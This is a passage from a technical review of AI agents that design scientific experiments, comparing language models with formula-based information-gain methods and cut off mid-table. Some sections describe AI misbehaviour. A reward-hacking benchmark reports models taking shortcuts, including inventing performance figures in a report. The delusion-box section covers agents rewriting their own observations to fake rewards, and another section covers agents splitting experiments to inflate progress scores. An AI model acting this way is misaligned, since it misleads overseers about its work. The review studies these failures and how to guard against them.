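There is some evidence from physical laboratories too. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier catalyst search with 25 variables, in which a language model and a team of human experts each had 160 experiments. The model concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts tried a wider variety and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. But they spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, compared with about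 one hour for the model, and the model completed experiments twice as fast. If experiments are cheap and expert time is scarce, the model could still be the better choice.

Möller and colleagues read the literature as showing that language models do best when the options are categories, such as catalysts, and the chemistry resembles well-documented reactions. Bayesian optimisation is often better when the chemistry is obscure and the agent has to learn mostly from new results.

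### Letting a formula pick the question

The cleanest comparison between a language model's judgement and an explicit score is in *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025). Language models played 20 Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes-or-no questions.

At each turn, the language model lists possible answers to the puzzle, and the program discards any that contradict earlier replies. The model then suggests questions and gives the probability that each would get a "yes" if a given remaining answer were correct, for every remaining answer. The program uses these probabilities to score each question with the formula from Lindley's second route, predictive entropy minus average noise entropy, and asks the question with the highest score.

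In an example from the paper, the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is he European?" scores 0.80 bits. "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" scores only 0.01, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. The coin-toss test in the previous section scored zero for the same reason.

The researchers ran the game with six models and 100 targets in each category. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

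| How the program got its next question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote one directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o reasoned in writing first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o chose from the list of candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The formula chose from the list | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| The formula chose, without the check for contradictions | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across all models and categories, the full method beat direct questioning by an average of 37.4 percentage points. The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because the same model supplied the possibilities and the questions in both, and only the final choice differed. GPT-4o was much worse at recognising a good question than at writing one.

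The last row shows that using a formula does not guarantee a good choice. Without the check, the list filled up with possibilities that earlier answers had already ruled out, and the formula then did worse than GPT-4o's unaided questions on two of the three categories.

A second language model answered the questions in all these games, and its answers were free. Laboratories also have to deal with failed samples and with experiments that differ in cost, which 20 Questions does not test.

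### Model Discovery Agent

Murphy's system gives the language model a narrower job. The model writes candidate explanations as equations, and ordinary numerical code fits them, weighs them and selects the experiments.

In the main test, the system has to find the equation that gives the speed of an enzyme reaction from four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. The test set contains 57 simulated reactions, 48 of which combine several standard mechanisms. The system starts with three measurements, nine textbook equations and up to twelve more equations from the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

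It fits the constants in each equation to the data, then gives equation m a weight:

w_m ∝ exp(−BIC_m / 2), where BIC_m = −2 log L_m + C_m log N

L_m is the probability of the data under the fitted equation, C_m is the number of fitted constants and N is the number of measurements. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises equations that fit well only because they have many constants to adjust. The system then looks for the conditions x under which the weighted equations disagree most:

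V(x) = Σ_m w_m (μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here μ_m(x) is the speed that equation m predicts and μ̄(x) is the weighted average prediction. Suppose three equations have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under one set of conditions they predict speeds of 10, 10 and 11, which gives V = 0.16. Under another they predict 4, 9 and 14, which gives V = 15.25, so the system runs the second experiment.

After each result, the system refits all the equations. If the best equation's error is still too large, the system shows the language model where the current equations fail and asks for six more. It keeps at most 24 equations.

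V is a substitute for expected information gain that takes less computation. Information gain can't exceed the initial uncertainty, but V has no upper limit. The chemistry version of V also leaves out the measurement noise, which in these simulations is 1% of the reaction speed. V therefore tends to be higher for conditions in which the reaction runs fast, even though the noise is larger there too.

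The main competitor, LLM-AutoSciLab, combines a language model with a program that searches for equations. Murphy also had GPT-5.6 Luna predict speeds from the data without writing an equation, once using experiments it had chosen itself and once using experiments Model Discovery Agent had chosen.

A run passed if its typical error on new conditions, measured in log(1 + speed), was below 0.05. After 25 measurements, Model Discovery Agent passed 78.4% of 171 runs and LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8%. Model Discovery Agent also predicted more accurately than GPT-5.6 Luna did with either set of experiments.

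Part of the advantage came from the language model's equations. With only the nine textbook equations, the pass rate after 15 measurements was 33 percentage points lower. Choosing experiments by V also helped. On twelve of the reactions, it reduced the error after 15 measurements to 31% of the error from random choice (95% interval 13% to 70%).

However, when GPT-5.6 Luna made the predictions, it did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those V chose. According to Murphy, this is because experiments that separate equations aren't necessarily the best examples for a model that predicts from examples. These comparisons show that V beats chance, but not that it beats the language model's judgement, because none of them fits the system's equations to experiments the language model chose.

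Murphy ran two harder tests, also in simulation. One used 30 virtual patients with diabetes, and the system chose four schedules of meals and insulin for each. It predicted blood glucose better than every alternative, but tied with simple regression methods on insulin levels. The other used six neurons with random electrical noise. The system again beat direct prediction by the language model, and equations that included the noise had 70% to 80% less error than those that ignored it.

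In the BoxingGym reruns, the system matched or beat its rival in five worlds. A sixth involved predicting students' test answers from eight yes-or-no results, which were too few for either approach. Both agents got worse as they collected data and ended up less accurate than a constant guess.

### A language model in charge of an optimiser

In La Agente Óptima, the language model usually leaves the choice of experiment to Bayesian optimisation. The model turns a plain-language request into a program that runs the campaign, and takes over again when the results need interpreting or the program needs changing. Möller and colleagues tried it on two physical machines.

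On the first, the goal was to find a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value. One suggested mixture contained more ethanol than the machine could prepare, so the program recorded it as 180°. The next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol. Later, two measurements failed at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best recipes so far, because a lamp behind the droplet had shifted slightly. The program recorded these as 180° too, which pushed the optimiser away from the most promising region.

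The experimenter found the problem with the lamp. The agent reviewed the results and worked out that its program should have treated failures as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid measurements. The best angle improved from 71.4° at the start to 68.1°. When the operator allowed one last experiment, the agent chose it directly and got 67.8°. It concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°.

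On the second machine, RoboChem-Flex, the yield of a light-driven reaction rose from 30%, the best of six starting experiments, to 59% over five days and 23 valid experiments. The campaign cost less and used less starting material than one directed by people. A single campaign on each machine can't show how much the language model added to the optimiser, but the droplet campaign shows that the model can introduce a serious error and find it.

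### What the overseer can inspect

When a language model chooses by reasoning in text, the overseer has no formula to check. They can read the model's reasons, but these may not be what produced the choice. They can instead test the model's behaviour. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes the shuffled-results check as a pass-or-fail test, which the agent passes only if its selections change when someone scrambles the feedback. This test is more specific about what to measure than Gupta and colleagues' count of hits, since an agent could change its selections without finding more hits. Passing shows only that the results affect the choice, not that the agent uses them well.

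A language model can use information that can't be entered into a formula. If the experimenter types "the lamp has moved, ignore the last two readings", the model can act on it immediately. A Gaussian process can't take that sentence as input, so someone has to change the data accordingly.

A hybrid gives the overseer more information to check. In BED-LLM, they can see the remaining possibilities, the probabilities behind each question and the scores of the rejected questions. If a choice looks odd, they can find the number that led to it and recalculate the score. In Model Discovery Agent, they can read the competing equations and see where the predictions differ. A chemist may be able to judge these without knowing any Bayesian statistics.

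But the score covers only the hypotheses on the list. A weight of 99% means an equation is far ahead of the others the system has considered, though the right one may be missing. The language model can also affect the weights indirectly. In the neuron tests, it set the permitted range of each parameter after seeing data, and Murphy warns that narrowing a range around a good fit can inflate an equation's weight. An overseer who recalculated the scores would get the same inflated weight.

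When a language model supervises an optimiser, the overseer has to check the code as well as the numbers it produces. La Agente Óptima logs the acquisition value, prediction and uncertainty for every suggestion. In the droplet campaign, the optimiser could have calculated all of these correctly and still gone wrong, because the error was in the line of code that turned a failed measurement into 180°. The language model may also write the objective. When the RoboChem-Flex operator asked for greener conditions, the agent devised its own "green score" from the amounts of catalyst, reagents and light. The score resembled ones that chemists had designed for earlier campaigns, but the operator had to read the formula to know what the system was now optimising for.

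## How an agent can score information gain without learning what matters

An agent told to maximise what it learns may not learn anything useful. Several different formulas are called information or curiosity, and some of them reward things that aren't learning. Even with the right formula, an agent can investigate an unknown that doesn't matter, and if it can only estimate its score, it may choose experiments because of errors in its estimates.

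### The noisy television

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When useful rewards are rare, as when the only one is at the exit of a maze, researchers often add an "intrinsic" reward for exploring. The simplest kind rewards the program for its own prediction errors, on the theory that it has something to learn wherever it predicts badly.

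*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the flaw in this idea back to 1991. If part of the environment is impossible to predict, the program's prediction errors never shrink, and it stays there collecting them. The usual illustration is a television showing static, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The problem is worse if the program has a remote control and can call up new static at any time.

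In a laboratory, the television could be a reaction whose average yield the agent already knows exactly, but whose yield varies between runs for reasons nobody controls, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A second reaction varies by only 2 points, but the agent's estimate of its average has a standard error of 8. The expected squared error is 15² = 225 for the first reaction and 2² + 8² = 68 for the second, so an agent rewarded for prediction error will keep repeating the first. The expected information gain from another run of the first reaction is zero, compared with ½ log₂(1 + 8²/2²) ≈ 2.04 bits from a run of the second.

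If an agent knows how noisy each experiment is, static doesn't raise its expected information gain, because the formula subtracts the noise, as it did in the coin-toss test Y. A real agent has to estimate the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split prediction error into noise, bias (the error of a model that fits badly on average) and variance, which more data would reduce. A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error. They therefore train the network to predict the noise as well as the outcome, and subtract the predicted noise from the reward.

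Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward improvement instead, a method they call learning-progress monitoring. The program updates its prediction model at regular intervals. A second network estimates how large an error the model would have made before its latest update, and the reward is the difference:

reward = expected log error before the update − log error after it

Static earns no reward on average, because the model predicts it as badly after the update as before. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model, and that it is zero when the gain is zero. A low reward therefore guarantees that the model learned little, but the proof doesn't rule out a high reward when the model learned little. This is a weaker result than their description of the reward as a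 monotone indicator of information gain.

In one simulated test, some images of handwritten digits were always followed by an identical copy and others by a random digit. With learning-progress monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of image fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts the predicted noise took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two kinds differently. Another test used a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. Some versions had a wall of flickering pixels or an action that replaced the program's view with a random photograph. Averaged over the noisy and noise-free versions, learning-progress monitoring reached 1,348 positions, 7.6% more than the next best method.

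This robustness can come with weaker exploration when there is no noise. In a noise-free task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, four of the six rival methods explored more than learning-progress monitoring. One of them rewarded disagreement among several models, much as BALD does. It covered 91% of the car's possible states without noise and 61% with it, compared with 77% and 67% for learning-progress monitoring. Learning-progress monitoring's six-point lead under noise is uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. A laboratory with clean measurements might do better with the method that rewards disagreement.

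### The alarm machine

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would do if it maximised its exploration reward perfectly. Any failure by such an agent must come from the reward itself rather than from poor training.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one half to "never", a quarter to the first possible moment, an eighth to the second, and so on.

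At startup the agent has to choose one of two modes, and it can't switch later. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display turns off. In play mode, it doesn't get this answer, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour whenever the agent presses a button. The digit depends on the button, and the colour depends on a fair coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

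Viteri and colleagues compare the modes without favouring any particular reward. They ask whether an agent that chose one mode could reconstruct the kind of record it would have obtained in the other, whatever the alarm is set to do. An agent that inspected can do this by copying down the alarm signals and tossing its own coins to make up the display's output. An agent that played can't reconstruct the startup answer, because a silence of any length fits both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. It can only guess, with an error of one half. An agent that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, so always inspecting is strictly better than any other policy.

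They then prove which mode each reward favours:

| Reward | What it pays for | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Observations that have been rare so far | Play, when scored over 64 steps or more |
| Surprise | Observations to which the agent gave a low probability | Play |
| Empowerment | The influence of the agent's actions on a later observation | Play |
| Information gain | A fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs | Inspect |
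| Brier gain | A fall in the expected squared error of its beliefs | Inspect |
| Belief movement | The distance its beliefs move at each step | Inspect |

Except for the count bonus, these results hold when later rewards are discounted by any fixed factor. Surprise fails because the coloured display is another noisy television. Empowerment fails because it rewards an agent for keeping its controls working, and inspection turns the display off. Three more rewards from reinforcement learning favour variety in actions or states. In separate small examples, the agents that scored best on these rewards read the one informative bit at most half the time.

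Information gain has a weakness here too, because if the agent adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting, each mode gives the same total of two bits, the entropy of its starting beliefs. After ten silent checks, an agent in play mode is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, and its average uncertainty keeps shrinking towards zero. But if the alarm is set for the fifteenth check, the agent is almost certain of the wrong answer. An overseer who cares about average accuracy may accept that, but one who has to rule out a rare delayed event, such as a slow build-up of pressure, needs the inspection.

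### Three bits in stages or four at once

Rewards for belief movement passed the alarm test but failed another. In this example there are sixteen equally likely worlds, which amounts to four unknown bits. An action called FULL reveals all four bits at once. The alternative, PARTIAL, reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Viteri and colleagues calculated the total reward for each, using two measures of how far beliefs move from old probabilities q to new probabilities p:

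| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement, Σ(√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement, Σ\|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Both movement rewards are higher for the action that reveals less. Under absolute movement, ruling out half of the remaining worlds always earns a reward of exactly 1, and no single step can earn more than 2, however much the agent learns from it. Three steps that each rule out half of the remaining worlds therefore earn more in total than any single step can.

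An agent can't raise its total information gain or Brier gain by splitting an experiment into stages. Each measure is the change in a number that depends only on the agent's current beliefs. When the agent adds up the changes, the intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on its starting and final beliefs. A laboratory agent rewarded for belief movement, however, would have a reason to replace one decisive experiment with several weaker ones, and its charts would show steady progress.

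Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a probability above zero, a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total information gain and higher total Brier gain. One policy explores strictly better than another if its records can reproduce the other's but not the reverse. The proof needs a finite number of worlds because it relies on the least likely one. If that world has probability a, an error that averages ε over all the worlds can't exceed ε/a in any one of them. With 1,000 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.0001 limits the error in each to 0.1. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds and no smallest probability, so there is no such limit.

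The theorem applies only to agents that exactly maximise undiscounted totals. It doesn't cover an agent that looks only one experiment ahead, such as the one that never started identifying its catalyst suppliers. It also doesn't guarantee that any policy can learn everything. In another of their examples, reading either of two unknown bits makes the other permanently unreadable. A chemist faces the same choice with a sample that is only large enough for one of two destructive tests.

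Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement even when there are infinitely many possible worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. In a numerical study of 22 small problems, a simplified version was better than Brier gain at reproducing longer experiments on 18. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier gain.

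### Fisher information gain

A similarly named objective, Fisher information gain, can lead an agent to choose experiments that leave the unknown parameters impossible to determine. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in those parameters. Statisticians have proposed maximising Fisher information gain because it is much easier to compute than Lindley's measure. Many common models have an exact formula for the Fisher information, which the agent only has to average over its prior.

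Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, proves that for a broad family of models this objective is a plain sum with one term for each run:

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)

Because no term depends on the other runs, repeating an experiment never makes it less valuable. The agent can find the setting with the highest φ and put every run there.

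In one of Overstall's examples, the average result is a + b·d², where d is a setting between −1 and 1, and a and b are unknown. Here φ(d) = 1 + d⁴, which is highest at d = 1 and d = −1. But d² is 1 at both ends, so runs there determine only the sum a + b. If the sum is 15, a = 10 with b = 5 fits as well as a = 0 with b = 15, no matter how many runs the agent does. If the agent moved half the runs to d = 0, where the average result is a, it could identify both parameters, but its score would fall from 2 to 1.5 per run.

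In another example, a drug enters the body and then leaves it. The rates of uptake and elimination are both unknown, and the researcher can take samples at any time in the first 24 hours. A numerical search showed that the design with the highest Fisher information gain takes every sample at hour 24, when the equation's uptake term has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

Overstall adds that this does no harm if Fisher information gain really is the aim and the analysis is Bayesian, because a proper prior still leads to a posterior. Fisher information gain needs caution as a default, and he advises checking that the chosen design can identify the parameters. Lindley's measure, scored jointly over all the runs, does account for repetition, as the two copies of test X showed. An overseer who sees "information gain" in a log should therefore ask which formula produced it.

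### Bits about the wrong unknown

Lindley's measure counts every bit of uncertainty equally, so the result depends on what the agent includes among its unknowns. In the earlier choice between hypotheses A and B, test X had an expected gain of 0.531 bits. Suppose the agent's unknowns also include ten irrelevant facts, such as whether the serial number on each of ten old vials is odd or even. If each is a fair coin toss as far as the agent knows, its total uncertainty rises from 1 bit to 11. Reading the ten labels would then gain the agent 10 bits, nearly nineteen times the expected gain from test X.

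After reading the labels, the agent could correctly report that it had resolved 91% of its uncertainty, although it would know no more about A and B than before. None of the safeguards against noise would help, because the labels give the agent information it didn't have. The theorem about finite worlds wouldn't help either, since it guarantees a higher score for learning more about anything on the list.

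Splitting one hypothesis into many has a similar effect. Suppose the agent divides A into 1,024 equally likely variants that differ only in an unimportant detail. The total uncertainty rises from 1 bit to 6, and five of those bits concern which variant is true. This could happen by accident when a language model writes the hypotheses, as it does in Model Discovery Agent, because near-duplicates are easy to generate.

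The remedy is to measure information about a stated target. Lindley's formula stays the same, but θ stands only for the quantity of interest, such as whether A or B is true. The agent still accounts for the other unknowns when it predicts results, but learning about them adds nothing to the score. Reading the labels now scores 0, and test X still scores 0.531. This change greatly raised accuracy in the earlier digit-recognition simulation.

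But targeting can make an agent neglect preparation. Suppose there is an even chance that the instrument for test X is wired backwards, so that it reports positives as negatives. Test X and a calibration run that checks the wiring each give zero bits about A and B alone, but together they give 0.531 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead and counts only bits about the target would have no reason to run either. An agent that also counted the wiring as an unknown would calibrate first, because that run gives a full bit about the wiring. A targeted agent therefore has to plan at least two steps ahead, or a person has to schedule the calibration.

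Someone also has to choose the target. If the agent can revise it during a campaign, it can bring the vials back in.

### The delusion box

Unlike the agent discussed so far, the one Ring and Orseau consider in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* can alter its observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that rewrites what it is about to observe.

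Ring and Orseau analyse four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The first maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, and it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. They argue that it will use the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it would get without the box. For r̄ = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. The second agent has a goal defined by what it observes, and it can program the box to show the goal achieved. The third earns a point for every correct prediction, so it can feed itself a constant signal and predict it perfectly. With a real instrument, an agent scored on prediction could take a similar shortcut by choosing a setting that saturates the detector, so that every reading is the same.

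The fourth agent seeks knowledge by looking for observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not consistently use the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can't give itself new knowledge because it already knows what it would put in. The box also hides the outside world, where there is still something to learn.

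Ring and Orseau call these arguments rather than theorems, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that they are not complete proofs. The claim about knowledge concerns an ideal agent that already knows which world it is in, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The agent might still try the box, since doing so could be informative.

Hibbard suggests another remedy, which would also work for agents with other goals. The agent should compute its score from the state of the world it infers, not from its raw observations. He shows with two examples how this can remove the incentive to tamper. The designer must specify in advance what the agent should look for in the world.

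Orseau says in the interview that the original knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments, because elsewhere it may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this kind of agent entropy-seeking and distinguishes it from an information-seeking one. This is the same as the distinction between predictive entropy and expected information gain.

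In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the information-seeking version, which maximises Lindley's quantity over all the environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones. They showed that it doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In toy experiments, the agent behaved as they expected.

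This doesn't make an information-seeking agent safe. It avoids an inescapable trap because it would learn nothing more there, and its calculation doesn't include harm to people. The argument that it can't fool itself also assumes that its memory is intact. If a fault wiped its records, the agent could score the same information gain again by relearning the same facts.

### When the search selects the estimator's mistakes

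No laboratory can run the ideal information-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter show that even a nearly optimal policy for it is computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can keep improving its answer, but there is no general way to tell when the answer is good enough. Every real agent therefore maximises an estimate of information gain, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

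Suppose an agent has 1,000 designs to choose from, each of which would yield 0.2 bits of information. Its estimates of those yields are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The agent runs the design with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 0.52 bits, but on average it gets 0.2. If one of the designs would really yield 0.4 bits, the agent would pick it only about one time in eight.

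The problem is worse when some estimates are less accurate than others. Suppose all 1,000 designs are still worth 0.2 bits, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.02 for 990 familiar designs and 0.3 for ten unfamiliar ones. One of the ten will get the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. The agent will appear to strongly prefer unfamiliar experiments, but it will be choosing them because its estimates of their value are the least accurate.

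Errors in estimating noise have the same effect. In the earlier signal-to-noise example, an agent that mistook a measurement noise of 40 points for one of 10 would overestimate the run's information gain sevenfold and would again be drawn to noise, as in the noisy television problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe estimating epistemic uncertainty in high-dimensional data, such as images, as an unsolved problem.

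The agent can run a simple check by scoring the winning design again with fresh simulated draws. In the first example, the new estimate would average 0.2 bits instead of 0.52, and the agent could then look more closely at several leading designs before choosing. The lower bounds described earlier also offer some protection, because they can't overstate a design's gain. But fresh draws don't help if the model that generates them is wrong, which is the problem robust design is meant to address.

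### Laboratories and language models

The evidence for all these failures comes from proofs, arguments, calculations and simulations. None of the studies reports such a failure in a physical laboratory, but none looked for one there, so these failures may happen in laboratories too. The droplet campaign run by La Agente Óptima shows that an ordinary coding mistake can distort a real search, but that agent was looking for a good mixture rather than for information.

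There is broader evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and first-hand. Some describe discoveries, while others describe programs that did what their task literally specified but defeated its purpose. Because these are selected anecdotes, they show that such exploitation happens but not how often.

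*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models, now superseded, took shortcuts in multi-step computing tasks that they could have completed honestly. The rate ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, a model that was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier instead wrote invented performance figures into the report. In 72% of the cases of reward hacking, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning.

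Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. The tasks were not scientific experiments and no model was maximising information gain, so the percentages don't apply to laboratories. But a laboratory can take the same precaution by storing the target, the noise estimates and the scoring code where the agent can read them but not change them. The list of hypotheses is harder to protect, because in systems such as Model Discovery Agent, the language model has to add to it.

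## What happens when the agent's uncertainty is wrong

Test X had an expected gain of 0.531 bits because the agent assumed that its result was right 90% of the time. If the result is right only 60% of the time, the agent still moves from 50% confidence in each hypothesis to 90% in the one the result favours, but that hypothesis is wrong 40% of the time.

The log score measures the damage. It is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth, so it starts at log₂ 0.5 = −1. After the test, it averages

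0.6 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.420

The agent expected to gain 0.531 bits but lost 0.420 bits on average. An agent that knew the true rate would have moved its credence only to 60% and gained 0.029 bits on average. The test is nearly useless, but only an overconfident agent would end up worse off on average for running it.

The loss doesn't appear in the agent's own figures. The agent's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits whatever the result, as it predicted, so its log would record a successful experiment.

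Repeating the test lowers the agent's expected score at first. After ten runs, the score is 0.697 bits below where it started, whereas an agent with the right rate would be 0.247 bits above. In one campaign out of six, most of the ten results favour the wrong hypothesis, and the agent ends up at least 98.8% sure of it. With enough runs, the agent would settle on the correct hypothesis, because the test is right more often than wrong, but few laboratories can wait that long.

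This is a case of misspecification, in which none of the possibilities the agent considers matches reality. The agent allows for both A and B, but assumes the test is right 90% of the time. If it had also allowed for a 60% test, and thought the two rates equally likely, its confidence would have risen only to 75% after the first result, and its expected loss would have been 0.049 bits. It would then have learned which rate was right by repeating the test, because two runs of a 90% test agree 82% of the time and two runs of a 60% test agree 52% of the time. Adding an unknown to the model is often the easiest remedy, but someone first has to suspect which unknown is missing.

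*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) treats some error of this kind as nearly inevitable. Common kernels assume that the yield varies smoothly, so models that use them predict poorly where a material suddenly changes phase. Most software also assumes that measurement noise is the same everywhere. These simplifications aren't always harmful, because a smooth model learns faster when it is close enough to the truth.

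### Why choosing the data makes it worse

In ordinary statistics, the data usually exist before anyone fits a model. If the model is wrong, the analysis will be wrong too, but someone can reanalyse the same data with a better model. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that experimental design relies on the model twice, first to choose the experiments and then to interpret them.

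Suppose the laboratory also has a test V, which the agent knows is right 75% of the time. V has an expected gain of 0.189 bits. The agent runs X instead, but only because it overrates X, expecting a gain of 0.531 bits.

Rainforth and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which the agent gets stuck querying similar designs and produces a poor dataset. The agent's probabilities cover its uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong, so it sees no reason to look elsewhere. Their extreme example is a straight-line model, y = a + b·d, where d is the setting and a and b are unknown. The variance of the predicted result is

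s²(d) = var(a) + 2d·cov(a, b) + d²·var(b)

This is a U-shaped curve in d, so it is always highest at one end of the permitted range. If the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative experiment is therefore at one end, whatever the prior.

That is fine if the relationship is a straight line. Suppose instead that a reaction yields 30% at 40 °C, 70% at 60 °C and 34% at 80 °C, with a measurement noise of 4 points. An agent that fits a straight line runs the reaction 20 times at 40 °C and 20 times at 80 °C. It then predicts a yield of 32% at 60 °C, with a standard error of 0.6 points. It expects 0.018 bits of information from a run at 60 °C and 0.035 bits from another run at either end, so it keeps choosing the ends. The standard error keeps shrinking, but the prediction for 60 °C remains about 38 points too low.

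A Gaussian process is less likely to have this problem, because its error range normally widens away from the data. But if its kernel treats 40 °C and 60 °C as nearly the same experiment, data at 40 °C will also narrow the error range at 60 °C. Spreading the first designs over the whole range, as RoboChem-Flex did with its first 15, gives some protection. Rainforth and colleagues say that the catastrophic cases are occasional, and that researchers have done little work on exactly how they arise.

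### Why the usual checks can pass

A standard calibration check sets aside some results and counts how many fall inside the predicted ranges. In the temperature example, every result comes from 40 °C or 80 °C, where the straight line fits perfectly. About 95% of the results set aside will fall inside the 95% ranges, so the model will pass.

The same data also make it hard to find a better model. According to Rainforth and colleagues, flaws in the model used to choose the data don't, in theory, affect a later Bayesian analysis, as long as that analysis uses a correct model. But a chemist who suspects a curve can't estimate its height between two temperatures from forty results taken only at those temperatures. The analysis would correctly give a very wide range, and the laboratory would have to run new experiments.

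When an agent is looking for the best recipe, the check fails for a different reason. The agent looks for designs that beat everything so far, and these are unlike the data it already has. Stanton and colleagues tested this on two artificial functions with 20 variables. The optimiser started with data from one corner of the space and used the upper confidence bound to choose three designs at a time. On a random subset of the existing data, the predicted ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. On the designs the optimiser chose, the rate varied widely. The second rate matters more because the agent acts on its predictions for the designs it is about to run.

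### Scoring a design against a rival model

The 0.420-bit loss has a general formula. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, call it expected generalised information gain, or EGIG. It takes two models, the one the agent uses, M, and a rival that might be the truth, M\*:

EGIG(x) = E[ log₂ p(θ | y, x, M) − log₂ p(θ | M) ], with θ and y drawn from M\*

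The agent updates its beliefs with M, but M\* produces the results. The expected gain is the ordinary expected information gain if the two models are the same, but it can be negative if they differ. For test X, it is −0.420.

Their other score, expected discriminatory information, or EDI, measures how well an experiment would expose the error:

EDI(x) = E[ log₂ p(y | x, M\*) − log₂ p(y | x, M) ], with y drawn from M\*

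A single run of test X has an EDI of zero, because both models predict a positive result half the time. Two runs on the same sample have an EDI of 0.338 bits, because the agent expects the two results to agree more often than they do. One run on a control sample where the chemists already know A is true has an EDI of 0.449 bits. The control gives no information about the sample the agent is investigating, so an agent that maximised information about A and B would never run it.

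Catanach and Das tried both scores in simulation. In one example, the agent's model describes a weight on a spring but leaves out a second weight attached to the first. Measuring only velocity gives the most information about the first weight, while a mixture of velocity and position better reveals the second. In a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, they looked for an extra sensor whose readings would stay useful if the model of the aircraft's motion were slightly wrong. EGIG's sensitivity to such errors varied about fourfold between designs, while information gain varied much less. Choosing a design with slightly less information gain could therefore make the results considerably more robust.

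If the model was right, the only loss is the information given up, which the designer can calculate before running anything. M\* is harder to supply because nobody knows the true model. In the spring example, Catanach and Das therefore averaged EDI over a range of plausible rivals, and in the aircraft example they looked for designs whose EGIG would change little if the model were slightly off. Neither approach covers a larger error that nobody has thought of.

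### Learning less from each result

Another group of methods assumes that the model is probably wrong somewhere and makes the agent learn more cautiously from everything. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits the result:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω ℓ)

The learning rate ω sets how far a result can move the agent. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and a smaller ω, it raises the likelihood to the power ω, which pulls the agent's conclusions back towards the prior. For test X, the effect on the expected log score is:

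| Learning rate ω | Confidence after one result | Change in score if the test is right 60% of the time | Change if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
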